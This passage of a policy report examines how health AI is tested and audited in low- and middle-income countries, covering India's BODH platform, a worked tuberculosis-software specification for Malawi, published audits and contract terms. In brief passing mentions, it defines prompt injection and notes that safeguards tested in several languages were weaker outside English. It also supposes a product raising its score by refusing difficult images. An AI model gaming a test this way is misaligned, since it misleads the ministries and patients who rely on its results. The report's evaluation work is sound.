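The most ambitious example in a lower-middle-income country is India's Benchmarking Open Data Platform for Health AI (BODH). Rai's *JP Nadda launches SAHI, BODH to power AI in healthcare* reports that the health minister launched it in February 2026. The Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kanpur developed it with the National Health Authority, which runs India's public health insurance scheme and digital health network. The two agreed in September 2024 to build it, according to BioSpectrum India's *National Health Authority and IIT Kanpur sign MoU* (2024).

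Much less of the platform is visibly working than officials have announced:

| Part of BODH | Announcement | Evidence that it operates |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Health AI in general, before use at scale | Hackathon entries for three tasks, January 2026 |
| Measures | Performance, robustness, bias and how well results carry over to new settings | Organisers chose the most accurate entries |
| Data | Diverse, anonymised records from real patients | "Golden Datasets" of unstated size and origin |
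| Results | Benchmarks that the public can verify | No scores in the official accounts of January, March and July 2026 |

The Tribune reports the announced measures, and Ang's *India to harness ABDM data to develop public AI* describes the plan for public benchmarks. IIT Kanpur (2026) gives the best account of what is operating. It reports that the platform was running at the National Health Authority in January and that the Indian Council of Medical Research was piloting it. The hackathon drew 374 registrations. Participants built models to estimate bone age and to detect cataracts and diabetic eye disease, and the organisers scored them on the platform, so it has been used to test outsiders' models at least once.

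In May, though, the National Health Authority still described the platform as under development, according to Rediff's *How India Is Leading The Way In Health AI Benchmarking* (2026). IMPRI's *SAHI and BODH* (2026), a commentary by a student at Delhi University, found no figures on how many tools BODH had validated. The Press Information Bureau's official descriptions, *Trust, Diversity and Inclusion* (2026) and *Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission* (2026), name no participating hospitals and give no pass mark.

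Those descriptions also differ on BODH's purpose. The March one presents it as a way to test AI before it is used at scale. The July one describes a place where developers train models at the hospitals and take away only the updated weights, which are the numbers a model learns. Both services are useful, but BODH would need to use different hospitals, or at least different patients, for training and testing. The July description's claim of "total privacy" is also too strong, because a model's weights can retain traces of individual records.

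Millennium Post's *Health Minister JP Nadda launches BODH AI at India AI Impact Summit* reports that BODH resolves a "trilemma" between reliability, openness and coverage. If anyone can download the test data, developers can train on them, and the scores become unreliable. A small secret collection gives reliable scores for only a few places. Records from thousands of clinics would cover the country, but privacy rules prevent their public release. BODH combines central, private test sets with access to records across the digital health network. That could work, provided each published score is labelled with which of the two it came from.

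By July the network held 1.04 billion health records for 930 million accounts, which is only about one record per account. A record may be a prescription, which is little help in testing software that reads X-rays. India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare warns in its *Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare for India* (2026), known as SAHI, that data good enough for administration may not be good enough for clinical AI.

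Small clinics have contributed very little to the network so far. The government introduced a simple records system for them in June, and a few weeks later more than 2,200 facilities had joined but had created only about 1,600 records in total. The number of records should rise, but a test set drawn from the network today would mostly cover better-equipped facilities.

Two other plans could skew the data. Officials told Rediff that the benchmarking work aims to strengthen AI that processes insurance claims, of which the public scheme handles nearly 40,000 a day. A claim records what a hospital billed for, which isn't always what the patient had. IIT Kanpur's *UP Digital Health Stack* proposes an exchange where patients sell access to their records and developers bid for it. Patients who choose to sell may differ from those who come to a clinic.

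### Sandboxes and other shared platforms

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a new product on a limited number of real patients, for a fixed time and under supervision, before the regulator decides what rules the product should follow. Products could go through a test bed first, so that software that fails on stored X-rays doesn't reach patients. SAHI recommends both test beds and sandboxes, with criteria for continuing, changing or stopping each pilot.

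The word "sandbox" can mislead buyers, because India's digital health network also uses it for a simulated copy of the network where every new app must be tested before a security audit. Neither the test nor the audit checks whether an app reads X-rays correctly.

| | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| BODH | Accuracy of health AI on Indian patients | Pilot in January 2026, launch in February |
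| Digital health network's sandbox | Whether apps work with the network | In use, compulsory for new apps |
| Voice of India | Speech, language models and document processing | Launch in August 2026 |
| Global Initiative on AI for Health | Standards and guidance for governments | Benchmarking pilot still a plan in March 2025 |

Voice of India comes from AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras, and the company Josh Talks AI. Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026) says the platform tests systems on Indian languages, accents and dialects, as well as safety and Indian legal reasoning. A language test bed is easier to set up than a medical one because organisers can pay people to record new questions at short notice, whereas a tuberculosis programme has to wait for people with tuberculosis. Malawi could therefore start by testing its Chichewa phone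 line and use what it learns to test the X-ray software.

International efforts are further from running tests. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, and WHO started a focus group on health AI in 2018. The group spent five years on a benchmarking framework, according to ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health*. The Global Initiative on AI for Health replaced the group in 2023, and ITU describes a first phase in 12 to 18 countries.

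A meeting report from ITU (2025) shows how much remained to be done. Testing models across hospitals without moving the data was part of the last and most expensive of four goals. The evaluation group decided to write toolkits that ministries could adapt to their own capacity, rather than certify or evaluate particular products. WHO was still looking for money so that participation would not be limited to experts who could pay their own way. The initiative remains active, and WHO's *Global call for AI for health case studies* invited examples for a meeting in Hangzhou, China, in September 2026.

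A shared format for describing datasets may be the most useful product for Malawi. With it, Malawi and Zambia could use the same scoring program while each kept its X-rays on its own computers, though somebody would still have to run the tests.

### Including the clinics that are hardest to reach

If data stay where they are, the model has to run on site. A rural clinic may have no computer that can run it, so a test bed that requires one will leave out the places where the model is most likely to fail. Staff could take a laptop from clinic to clinic, or a district hospital could hold the records under an agreement that the clinic can end.

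A test bed should use the same kinds of equipment that patients will encounter, including the oldest X-ray machine still in service. Stored images can't show what happens when the power fails or an upload takes 90 seconds, so a few clinics also need to run the software live on their own connections. A test bed for a phone line should use real calls in local languages, with the background noise and English words left in.

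Test datasets should keep poor-quality images. "Golden" datasets usually have carefully checked labels, but the same care often leads curators to discard blurred images. Developers should ask BODH whether its Golden Datasets still contain them. If a clinic would refer people with unreadable images, the test should count those images as referrals, as the Zambian eye study did. Otherwise a product could improve its score by refusing difficult images.

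Local people should also choose some of the questions used to evaluate the software. A developer has little reason to measure how often it flags people who have already recovered from tuberculosis, but nurses who have to send them for another sputum test might want to know. A panel of nurses, patients and laboratory staff could add such questions and refuse new uses of the data.

### A specification for the tuberculosis software

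A specification for Malawi could fit on one page. The numbers here are illustrative, except the overall pass mark, which uses WHO's minimum targets.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Task | Choose who gives sputum at a screening visit |
| Sites | One city chest clinic, two district hospitals and five rural clinics with portable machines |
| Patients | Everyone aged 15 or over, in order of arrival, all with a sputum test |
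| Sample | 139 cases from rural clinics and 139 from the other sites, with at least 139 of the 278 in people with HIV |
| Unreadable X-rays | Stay in the test and count as referrals |
| Overall pass | At least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity at the submitted threshold |
| Group pass | At least 121 of 139 cases found in rural clinics, and an equivalent result for people with HIV |
| Speed | An answer within ten minutes for 95% of patients at two live rural sites |
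| Expiry | Any software update, or two years |

The figure of 121 allows for chance. A product that finds 121 of 139 cases has a measured sensitivity of 87%, and its true sensitivity is unlikely to be below 80%. Each of the five rural clinics would have only about 28 cases, too few to pass or fail a product on that clinic's result alone. The test bed should still publish each clinic's result as a possible warning.

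If 3% of people have tuberculosis, finding 278 cases means screening about 9,300 people, at a cost of roughly $120,000 in sputum tests. That is a lot for one product, but if ten products use the collection it comes to $12,000 each. Suppose one of them gets these results:

| Sites | Cases | Found | Sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| City and district | 139 | 133 | 96% |
| Rural | 139 | 118 | 85% |
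| All | 278 | 251 | 90% |

The product meets the overall target but fails in rural clinics, where its true sensitivity could be as low as 78%. The ministry could buy it for hospitals and describe the rural failures to the developer. Without separate results for rural clinics, the ministry would have installed the software everywhere.

### How test beds go wrong

Developers can tune a product to the test without seeing the data. A product that truly finds 80% of rural cases has only about a 2% chance of finding at least 121 of 139 by luck. If the developer submits 20 versions and each has the same independent chance, the chance that at least one passes is more than a third. Versions of one product make many of the same mistakes, so the real figure would be lower, but the best of 20 scores would still overstate how well the product works. The same is true of the winning scores in a large hackathon.

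The 2024 plan for BODH included a database that protects against "statistical dredging" (searching through many results until one looks good by chance). A test bed can also limit each developer to, say, two submissions a year, publish the number of attempts, and hold back some patients' data for a final check.

A collection also becomes outdated as clinics buy new machines and the mix of patients changes. Replacing a third of the Malawian cases each year would keep it reasonably current. The team should still keep the cases it replaces, because two versions of a product can be compared fairly only on the same patients.

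A test bed with data from only one city can give misleading results for the rest of the country, even if the collection is large. In the Indian house-to-house study, results varied widely between sites that used the same software and camera. SAHI recommends data from many kinds of facility, not just a few well-resourced ones, and IMPRI suggests that BODH publish standards on which groups of people its datasets should represent. A list of sites with the number of patients from each would be a good start.

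A pass doesn't prove that a product helps patients, though it is easily mistaken for proof. Nisheeth Srivastava, who led BODH's development, told Millennium Post that he expects it to replace randomised trials as the default tool for independent audits of health AI. A test bed is certainly faster and cheaper than a trial for checking accuracy, and ITU notes that few AI models have been through a trial. But stored records can't show whether patients do better, and at Penda in Kenya, better notes didn't clearly lead to fewer treatment failures. Rediff's *Experts Stress Real-World AI Evaluation For Safe Healthcare Deployment* (2026) reports that speakers at an Indian medical AI meeting in October 2026 also warned that good results in development or a pilot don't guarantee safe use in hospitals. A certificate could prevent some of this confusion by giving the result in one sentence, such as "found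 251 of 278 cases at eight sites; effect on treatment unknown".

Test beds also need funding after they launch. IMPRI finds no clear budget for SAHI's 32 recommendations, which include test beds and sandboxes. In Malawi, replacing a third of the cases every year would take about 3,100 new patients and $40,000 in sputum tests, not counting staff pay. Developers' fees could cover part of this, if developers paid before knowing the result and start-ups paid less. But a test bed that depends on fees has an incentive to please the developers who pay them. A ministry that can't commit public money for several years may do better to fund one good, clearly dated study than to open a test bed that keeps issuing certificates based on old X-rays.

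## Audits, contracts and institutions that link developers with affected countries

A test bed may show that the tuberculosis software misses too many cases in Malawi's rural clinics, but the developer can ignore the result. The developer will probably fix the software only if someone can withhold something it wants, such as payment from the health ministry, a grant, or a regulator's approval to sell the product.

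### How rarely anyone audits these systems

An audit is a structured evaluation of a specific system by someone other than its developer, with documented findings. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, count fewer than twenty published audits and assessments in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found no full published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Yet researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

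The exact number of audits is uncertain. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the number at ten to fifteen under their strictest definition, but they describe only six published audits that seem to meet it. Three are Indian tests of commercial face and speech services. The others examined hospital software in Brazil, a system for predicting teenage pregnancies in Argentina, and face recognition in Buenos Aires.

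They also leave out medical accuracy studies. The comparison of 12 tuberculosis products on South African X-rays was independent, covered specific products and published its findings, so it seems to qualify. The gap is therefore narrower in medical imaging than the count suggests. It may well be as wide as they say for systems that help make decisions in welfare, hiring and policing, where publishing accuracy studies is less established.

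The paper comes from Eticas, whose commercial arm sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an association of algorithmic auditors, so both have an interest in reporting a shortage. But Eticas has also had access to systems that outsiders rarely get to examine.

### A child-welfare score that missed one case in four

In 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a model that a Latin American government used to find children at risk. The model covered 3.9 million children and used 280 pieces of information from seven sets of official records, including school and criminal records. Each month, childhood offices in pilot municipalities received alerts for the 5% of children with the highest scores.

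Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but nobody published it, so outsiders can't check the findings. Galdon Clavell and Magaard are not allowed to name the country and say only that it is in the Southern Cone, the southern part of South America. That region includes two high-income countries, Chile and Uruguay, so the country may not be low- or middle-income.

The model predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that separated them from their family, though officials presented the score as a measure of the child's vulnerability. According to the audit, the developers chose this outcome because the model could predict it better than the alternatives. Many mistreated children never enter such a programme, because it has no room, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never hears about them. The model therefore identified children who resembled the agency's past cases.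 Programme entry was a convenient substitute for vulnerability, as healthcare spending is for illness.

The model's advertised AUC was 0.94. At the threshold for an alert, it detected 73% of the children who entered a programme. AUC measures how often the model scores a case above a non-case, so it doesn't depend on how common cases are, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard are wrong to say that it was inflated because so few children enter a programme. The problem is that a caseworker who hears "94%" can't tell from it which threshold is in use or how many alerts are correct.

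About 3 children in every 1,000 entered a programme, which is enough to work out the positive predictive value (PPV):

| Per 1,000 children | Entered a programme | Did not | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alert | 2.2 | 47.8 | 50 |
| No alert | 0.8 | 949.2 | 950 |
| Total | 3 | 997 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is 2.2 / 50, or about 4%, even though specificity is 95%. If the alert system covered all 3.9 million children, it would produce 195,000 alerts, about 8,500 of them for true cases. About 3,200 other children would enter a programme without an alert.

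The model can still be useful with a PPV of 4%. A child with an alert was about 15 times as likely as the average child to enter a programme, so an office could reasonably use the list to decide which families to offer help first. The list would be a terrible basis for taking a child away. Some of the 96% of children who had an alert but didn't enter a programme may also have needed help without being separated from their families, but the model's target makes it impossible to tell how many.

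The developers had excluded 16- and 17-year-olds, and children with no information about their parents, from both training and testing. The model still scored these children every month, and nobody knew how accurate those scores were.

The model also gave indigenous children higher risk scores than others, although its developers had removed indigenous status from the data. Children with national citizenship were 1.62 times as likely as foreign children to get a high-risk prediction, perhaps because many migrant children lack an identity number and so appear in fewer records. The true risks may also differ between groups, so checking whether the model was less accurate for any group requires accuracy figures for each one. The audit therefore recommended recording indigenous and migrant status for evaluation only, which seems better than deleting it.

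Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't know whether the government followed any of their advice. They assume the system is still running.

### Hospital alerts in Brazil and thirteen lighter reviews

In 2021, the Inter-American Development Bank published an audit of Robot Laura that it had commissioned from Eticas. Robot Laura is a Brazilian system that uses vital signs from the previous 24 hours to predict which hospital patients will get worse. By 2021, it had handled 8.6 million visits at 40 hospitals and clinics. Eticas used 2,874 records from one hospital in southern Brazil for the audit.

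The system predicted death for 31.2% of the men and 26.2% of the women, while 17.4% of the men and 12.3% of the women actually died. Its developers had accepted false alarms to miss fewer deaths. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 67.9% of the alerts for men were correct, compared with 39.3% for women. The system also missed a larger share of deaths among young women, and Eticas recommended warning hospital staff about this.

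The evidence for that last finding is thin. The audit put false negatives at 5–6%. If that is the share of deaths the system missed, it missed only about 18 to 30 in the whole dataset. Each age and sex group would then include only a handful of missed deaths, so one or two patients could account for much of the difference. The developer also supplied the records, so a favourable selection is hard to rule out. A larger test on records someone else chose would settle both doubts.

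Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas and the German development agency GIZ carried out lighter reviews of thirteen systems in sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, including a landslide warning system in Rwanda and an app for cashew disease in Ghana. Most of the systems were at an early stage, when changes are easier to make. For a Ugandan system that estimates coffee yields from photographs, the reviewers recommended improving the balance of men and women in the training data and removing farmers' identities before any public release.

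The team behind an AI farming adviser for Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar had checked its answers against prepared questions. But the team had no plan for AI failures and no structured defence against prompt injection, in which someone writes text that makes a language model ignore its instructions. Several organisations supplied the data, the model and the service, so the reviewers asked who would be responsible if a farmer got harmful advice.

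The reviewers found something to fix in all thirteen systems, though an expert can suggest improvements to almost anything. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't report how many teams made the changes or whether the systems then worked better. They point out that following the advice brought a team no certificate, no advantage in bidding for contracts and no extra funding.

### Whether the obstacle is money or skills

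Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that audits are rare because nobody requires or pays for them. They expect skilled auditors to emerge once someone does.

Some evidence in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a 2026 brief by Dias for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, suggests that demand for audits creates some work for auditors. Dias interviewed 20 people who evaluate AI in Asia, Latin America and Africa. One said that the companies in developing countries that have their AI checked are mainly those with international clients, and that they do it because of rules in rich countries, such as the EU's AI Act.

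Dias also reports initial budgets for AI trust and safety of about $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil, compared with $65 million for Britain's AI safety institute. India's national AI plan is worth about $1.25 billion and Brazil's about $4.25 billion, so both countries seem to have set aside roughly 0.16% of their plans' value for trust and safety.

But Dias describes shortages that money can't fix quickly. Auditing takes people who understand statistics, law and the field being audited, and many of them leave for better-paid jobs abroad. Laws can also make audits harder. An AI research organisation in Kenya has had to use costly technical methods to test systems without moving personal data, although Dias thinks simply anonymising the data could protect privacy equally well. The brief isn't entirely independent of the Eticas paper, since Dias thanks Galdon Clavell and an Eticas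 colleague for their help.

Dias's interviewees also worry about a lack of computing power. This shortage matters for large comparisons of language models, one of which covered 30 models and required $38,001 in access fees and about 19,500 hours on specialised chips. The shortage matters much less to Malawi's ministry, which needs to run one product on a few thousand X-rays and would spend far more on sputum tests than on computing.

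Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, studied what stops AI projects from launching in LMICs. It listed 60 barriers and examined four of the most serious: a lack of local data, poor internet and equipment, misunderstandings between developers and officials, and slow or missing regulation. It also considered a lack of funding a top barrier, but left it out as beyond the study's scope. The researchers relied on 13 interviews and their own judgement, and asked about launching projects rather than auditing them.

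Still, the interviews suggest that money is not always enough to secure skilled staff. One organisation warned that charities in LMICs might fail to find machine-learning specialists even when they could afford them. Engineers at a start-up in one LMIC earned about a third of a Silicon Valley salary, but several times what most of their colleagues earned. The interviewee expected such a gap to cause resentment.

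The two groups also disagree about how much money there is. Rethink Priorities estimates that donors have committed about $33 million a year to socially useful AI in LMICs since 2017. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put dedicated annual funding for AI in development at $350–600 million, without giving a source. They may be counting different things, but the gap affects how much testing funders could pay for. If funders spent 2% of this money on local tests that cost $60,000 each, as the sputum tests in Malawi would, they could pay for 11 tests a year under the lower estimate and 117 to 200 under the higher one.

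Two of the cases that Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe suggest that auditors need the right to inspect a system and publish their findings, as well as money and skills. Amnesty International had the resources to audit a system in the Indian state of Telangana that links people's records across databases and can affect their access to welfare. But nobody had secured the right to inspect the system, and Amnesty had to stop because it couldn't get access. The child-welfare audit had a client, an experienced team and plenty of data, but no secured right to publish the findings, and the report never came out.

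### Funders, regulators and courts

Galdon Clavell and Magaard think funders are best placed to secure those rights, because about a dozen institutions provide most of the dedicated money. To their knowledge, none of these institutions makes independent evaluation a binding condition. The World Bank's rules on the environmental and social effects of its projects don't mention AI.

For funders, the best precedent comes from medical research. In 2005, medical journal editors began requiring researchers to register trials in advance as a condition of publication, and registrations on the main American site tripled within two years. Among large, publicly funded heart trials, the share that reported a benefit fell from 57% before registration became compulsory to 8% afterwards, though other changes in research may explain part of that fall. Testing software on thousands of patients costs much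 more than registering a trial, so funders may meet more resistance than the editors did.

Funders have a conflict of interest, too, because an unfavorable audit can embarrass whoever paid for the system. In the child-welfare case, the international institution that had funded the model prompted the audit, and the report still disappeared. A funder that requires an audit should therefore promise in advance to publish it.

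Newer funding could also tie projects to a single supplier. In May 2026, Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership that offers grants, technical support and credits for using Anthropic's models in health, education and other fields in LMICs. Galdon Clavell and Magaard expect it to pay for real services, but worry about what will happen to those services when the credits run out. They recommend independent evaluation, and tests that work with any company's model.

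Regulators can in principle keep a product off the market, but according to Rethink Priorities, only some LMICs have formal rules for software as a medical device. A policy researcher at the health organisation PATH told Rethink Priorities that a small market may not justify the cost of extra trials. If Malawi, Zambia and Mozambique each required a separate trial, a developer might avoid all three. Joint reviews could reduce that risk. In East Africa and French-speaking West Africa, some joint programmes for reproductive health products cut registration times by about half, though some national agencies took part more than others.

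A legal duty to audit can also achieve little. New York City requires annual bias audits of hiring algorithms, but fewer than 5% of covered employers had published one, according to research that Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite.

Courts can sometimes order an examination of an AI system when nobody else will. Two civil-society groups challenged Buenos Aires's use of face recognition to find fugitives, and the court ordered technical examinations, which showed that officials had also searched for more than 15,000 people who weren't on the fugitive list. In 2022, a judge declared the system's use unconstitutional. The remedy was strong, but it came after the harm, and few patients in Malawi could afford such a case.

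### Terms for the tuberculosis contract

Malawi's ministry doesn't have to wait for a funder or a new law, because it can put its conditions in the purchase contract. Galdon Clavell and Magaard recommend that governments demand relevant tests, independent evaluation, incident reports and clear liability, but they offer no model wording. For the tuberculosis software, the main terms could look like this, with illustrative numbers:

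| Term | What the contract could say |
|---|---|
| Local test results | The ministry holds back 30% of the price until the software passes the local test, including in rural clinics and among people with HIV |
| Version notices | The developer gives 60 days' notice of every update, and clinics can keep the old version until the ministry has tested the new one |
| Access for auditors | An auditor chosen by the ministry can run the software on any X-rays, see the scores and publish the findings within 90 days |
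| Error reporting | The developer reports serious faults anywhere in the world within 7 days and fixes those that Malawian clinics report within 60 |
| Exit rights | The ministry can leave without penalty if the software fails a later test, and keeps its X-rays, scores and laboratory results in a usable format |

If the software cost $400,000, the ministry would hold back $120,000, twice the cost of the sputum tests in the local test. A developer that expected to fail would have good reason to improve the software first or not bid.

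The notice period matters because an update can shift every score, as it did with the South Korean tuberculosis product. Sixty days would give the ministry time to run its stored X-rays through the new version and choose a new threshold.

The auditor needs the software's scores, not just the list of people it flags, to work out whether a different threshold would fix a problem. The contract could let the developer correct factual mistakes in a draft report but not delay publication. The contract should also require the developer to name every group it left out of training, which might have exposed the problem with the 16- and 17-year-olds before the child-welfare model scored anyone.

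The ministry's right to end the contract is of little use if clinics can't work without the software. Nurses should keep asking patients about their symptoms so that the ministry can switch the software off without stopping screening. The contract should also bar the developer from training on Malawian X-rays without permission, including after the contract ends.

A large company may refuse these terms from a small country. Malawi would have more leverage if it bought jointly with its neighbours, or if the international scheme that already supplies tuberculosis software put the same terms in all its contracts. Strict terms could also shut out small local developers, who can't easily wait for 30% of their money. The ministry could pay them in stages during the test, and set looser terms where mistakes do less damage. A chatbot that summarises public reports, like one of the Ugandan systems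 that Eticas reviewed, needs less scrutiny than software that decides who gets a tuberculosis test.

Somebody at the ministry also has to enforce the contract. If nobody there can rerun the stored X-rays, the 60-day notice period will pass and the clinics will get the update untested.

### Who has a seat in international bodies

International bodies could write the tests and standards that such contracts refer to, but LMICs have had little say in some of these bodies. The clearest example is the network of national AI safety institutes, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

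*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AISI, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only LMIC. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count eleven members and include Singapore in the Global South, although it is a high-income country. India and China have their own AI safety bodies but aren't members.

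Galdon Clavell and Magaard object that these institutes study the most advanced models and ignore the systems that already affect people. The network's recent work partly addresses this objection. Around its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, the network completed its first guide to good practice for outside evaluators. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems rather than models alone, and the French institute wrote about what to test first when money and time are short.

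In 2025, several members, including Kenya, also tested safeguards in ten languages, among them Swahili and Telugu. Dias reports that the safeguards were weaker in languages other than English and that automatic translation of the data wasn't good enough. Malawi's Chichewa phone line may have the same problems.

At least ten of the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI come from LMICs, including Brazil, Nigeria, Pakistan, Senegal and Uganda, according to partial lists in UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel* and from IISD. The UN General Assembly (2025) asked for geographical balance and at most two members of any nationality. Newsday reported that the Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. One member, Vukosi Marivate of South Africa, worked on Masakhane's early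 translation models. Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chairs the panel with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

The panel assesses evidence but, according to the UN's *FAQ*, can't set rules or enforce standards. It released a preliminary report just before the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to every country, in Geneva in July 2026. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, the panel noted that 118 countries take no active part in major discussions of AI governance.

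A 2024 UN survey also found that 118 countries belonged to none of the seven main non-UN AI governance initiatives. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations to Geneva, so the figure of 118 probably reflects membership of those initiatives better than current participation in AI governance.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance can't regulate, so attending it doesn't give a country power over developers. Its main written result was a summary by its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw growing agreement that countries need the capacity to build and govern AI as well as access to it. South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, warned in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial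 Intelligence Governance* (2026) that developing countries could come to depend on foreign AI trained on their own national data.

Funding has progressed less. A week before the Dialogue, the UN Secretary-General was still promising to set out proposals for building countries' capacity "soon". Dias describes a planned UN fund for skills, computing power and data, but gives no amount and notes that the fund would help most if it also paid for evaluation.

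India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, partly to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. The government also launched BODH there. Dias doubts that the summit will lead to many more independent checks, because the event emphasised getting more people to use AI.

Two newer efforts involve more LMICs. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) reports that China has set up a World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai with 29 participating countries, though not India. ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, has a laboratory programme with ten pilot countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Gulf. IANS's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026) reports that an October workshop in New Delhi discussed requirements for a sandbox to check fairness, robustness and safety before wider use. That is closer to what Malawi needs than another declaration,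 but the workshop did not produce a working sandbox.

Membership in a body matters most when it writes guidance that buyers and auditors will follow. If a future version of the safety institutes' guide were written for fast internet and tests in English, a Malawian auditor could follow it exactly and still miss failures in rural clinics. Kenya is the only LMIC that can take part as a member when the network revises the guide.
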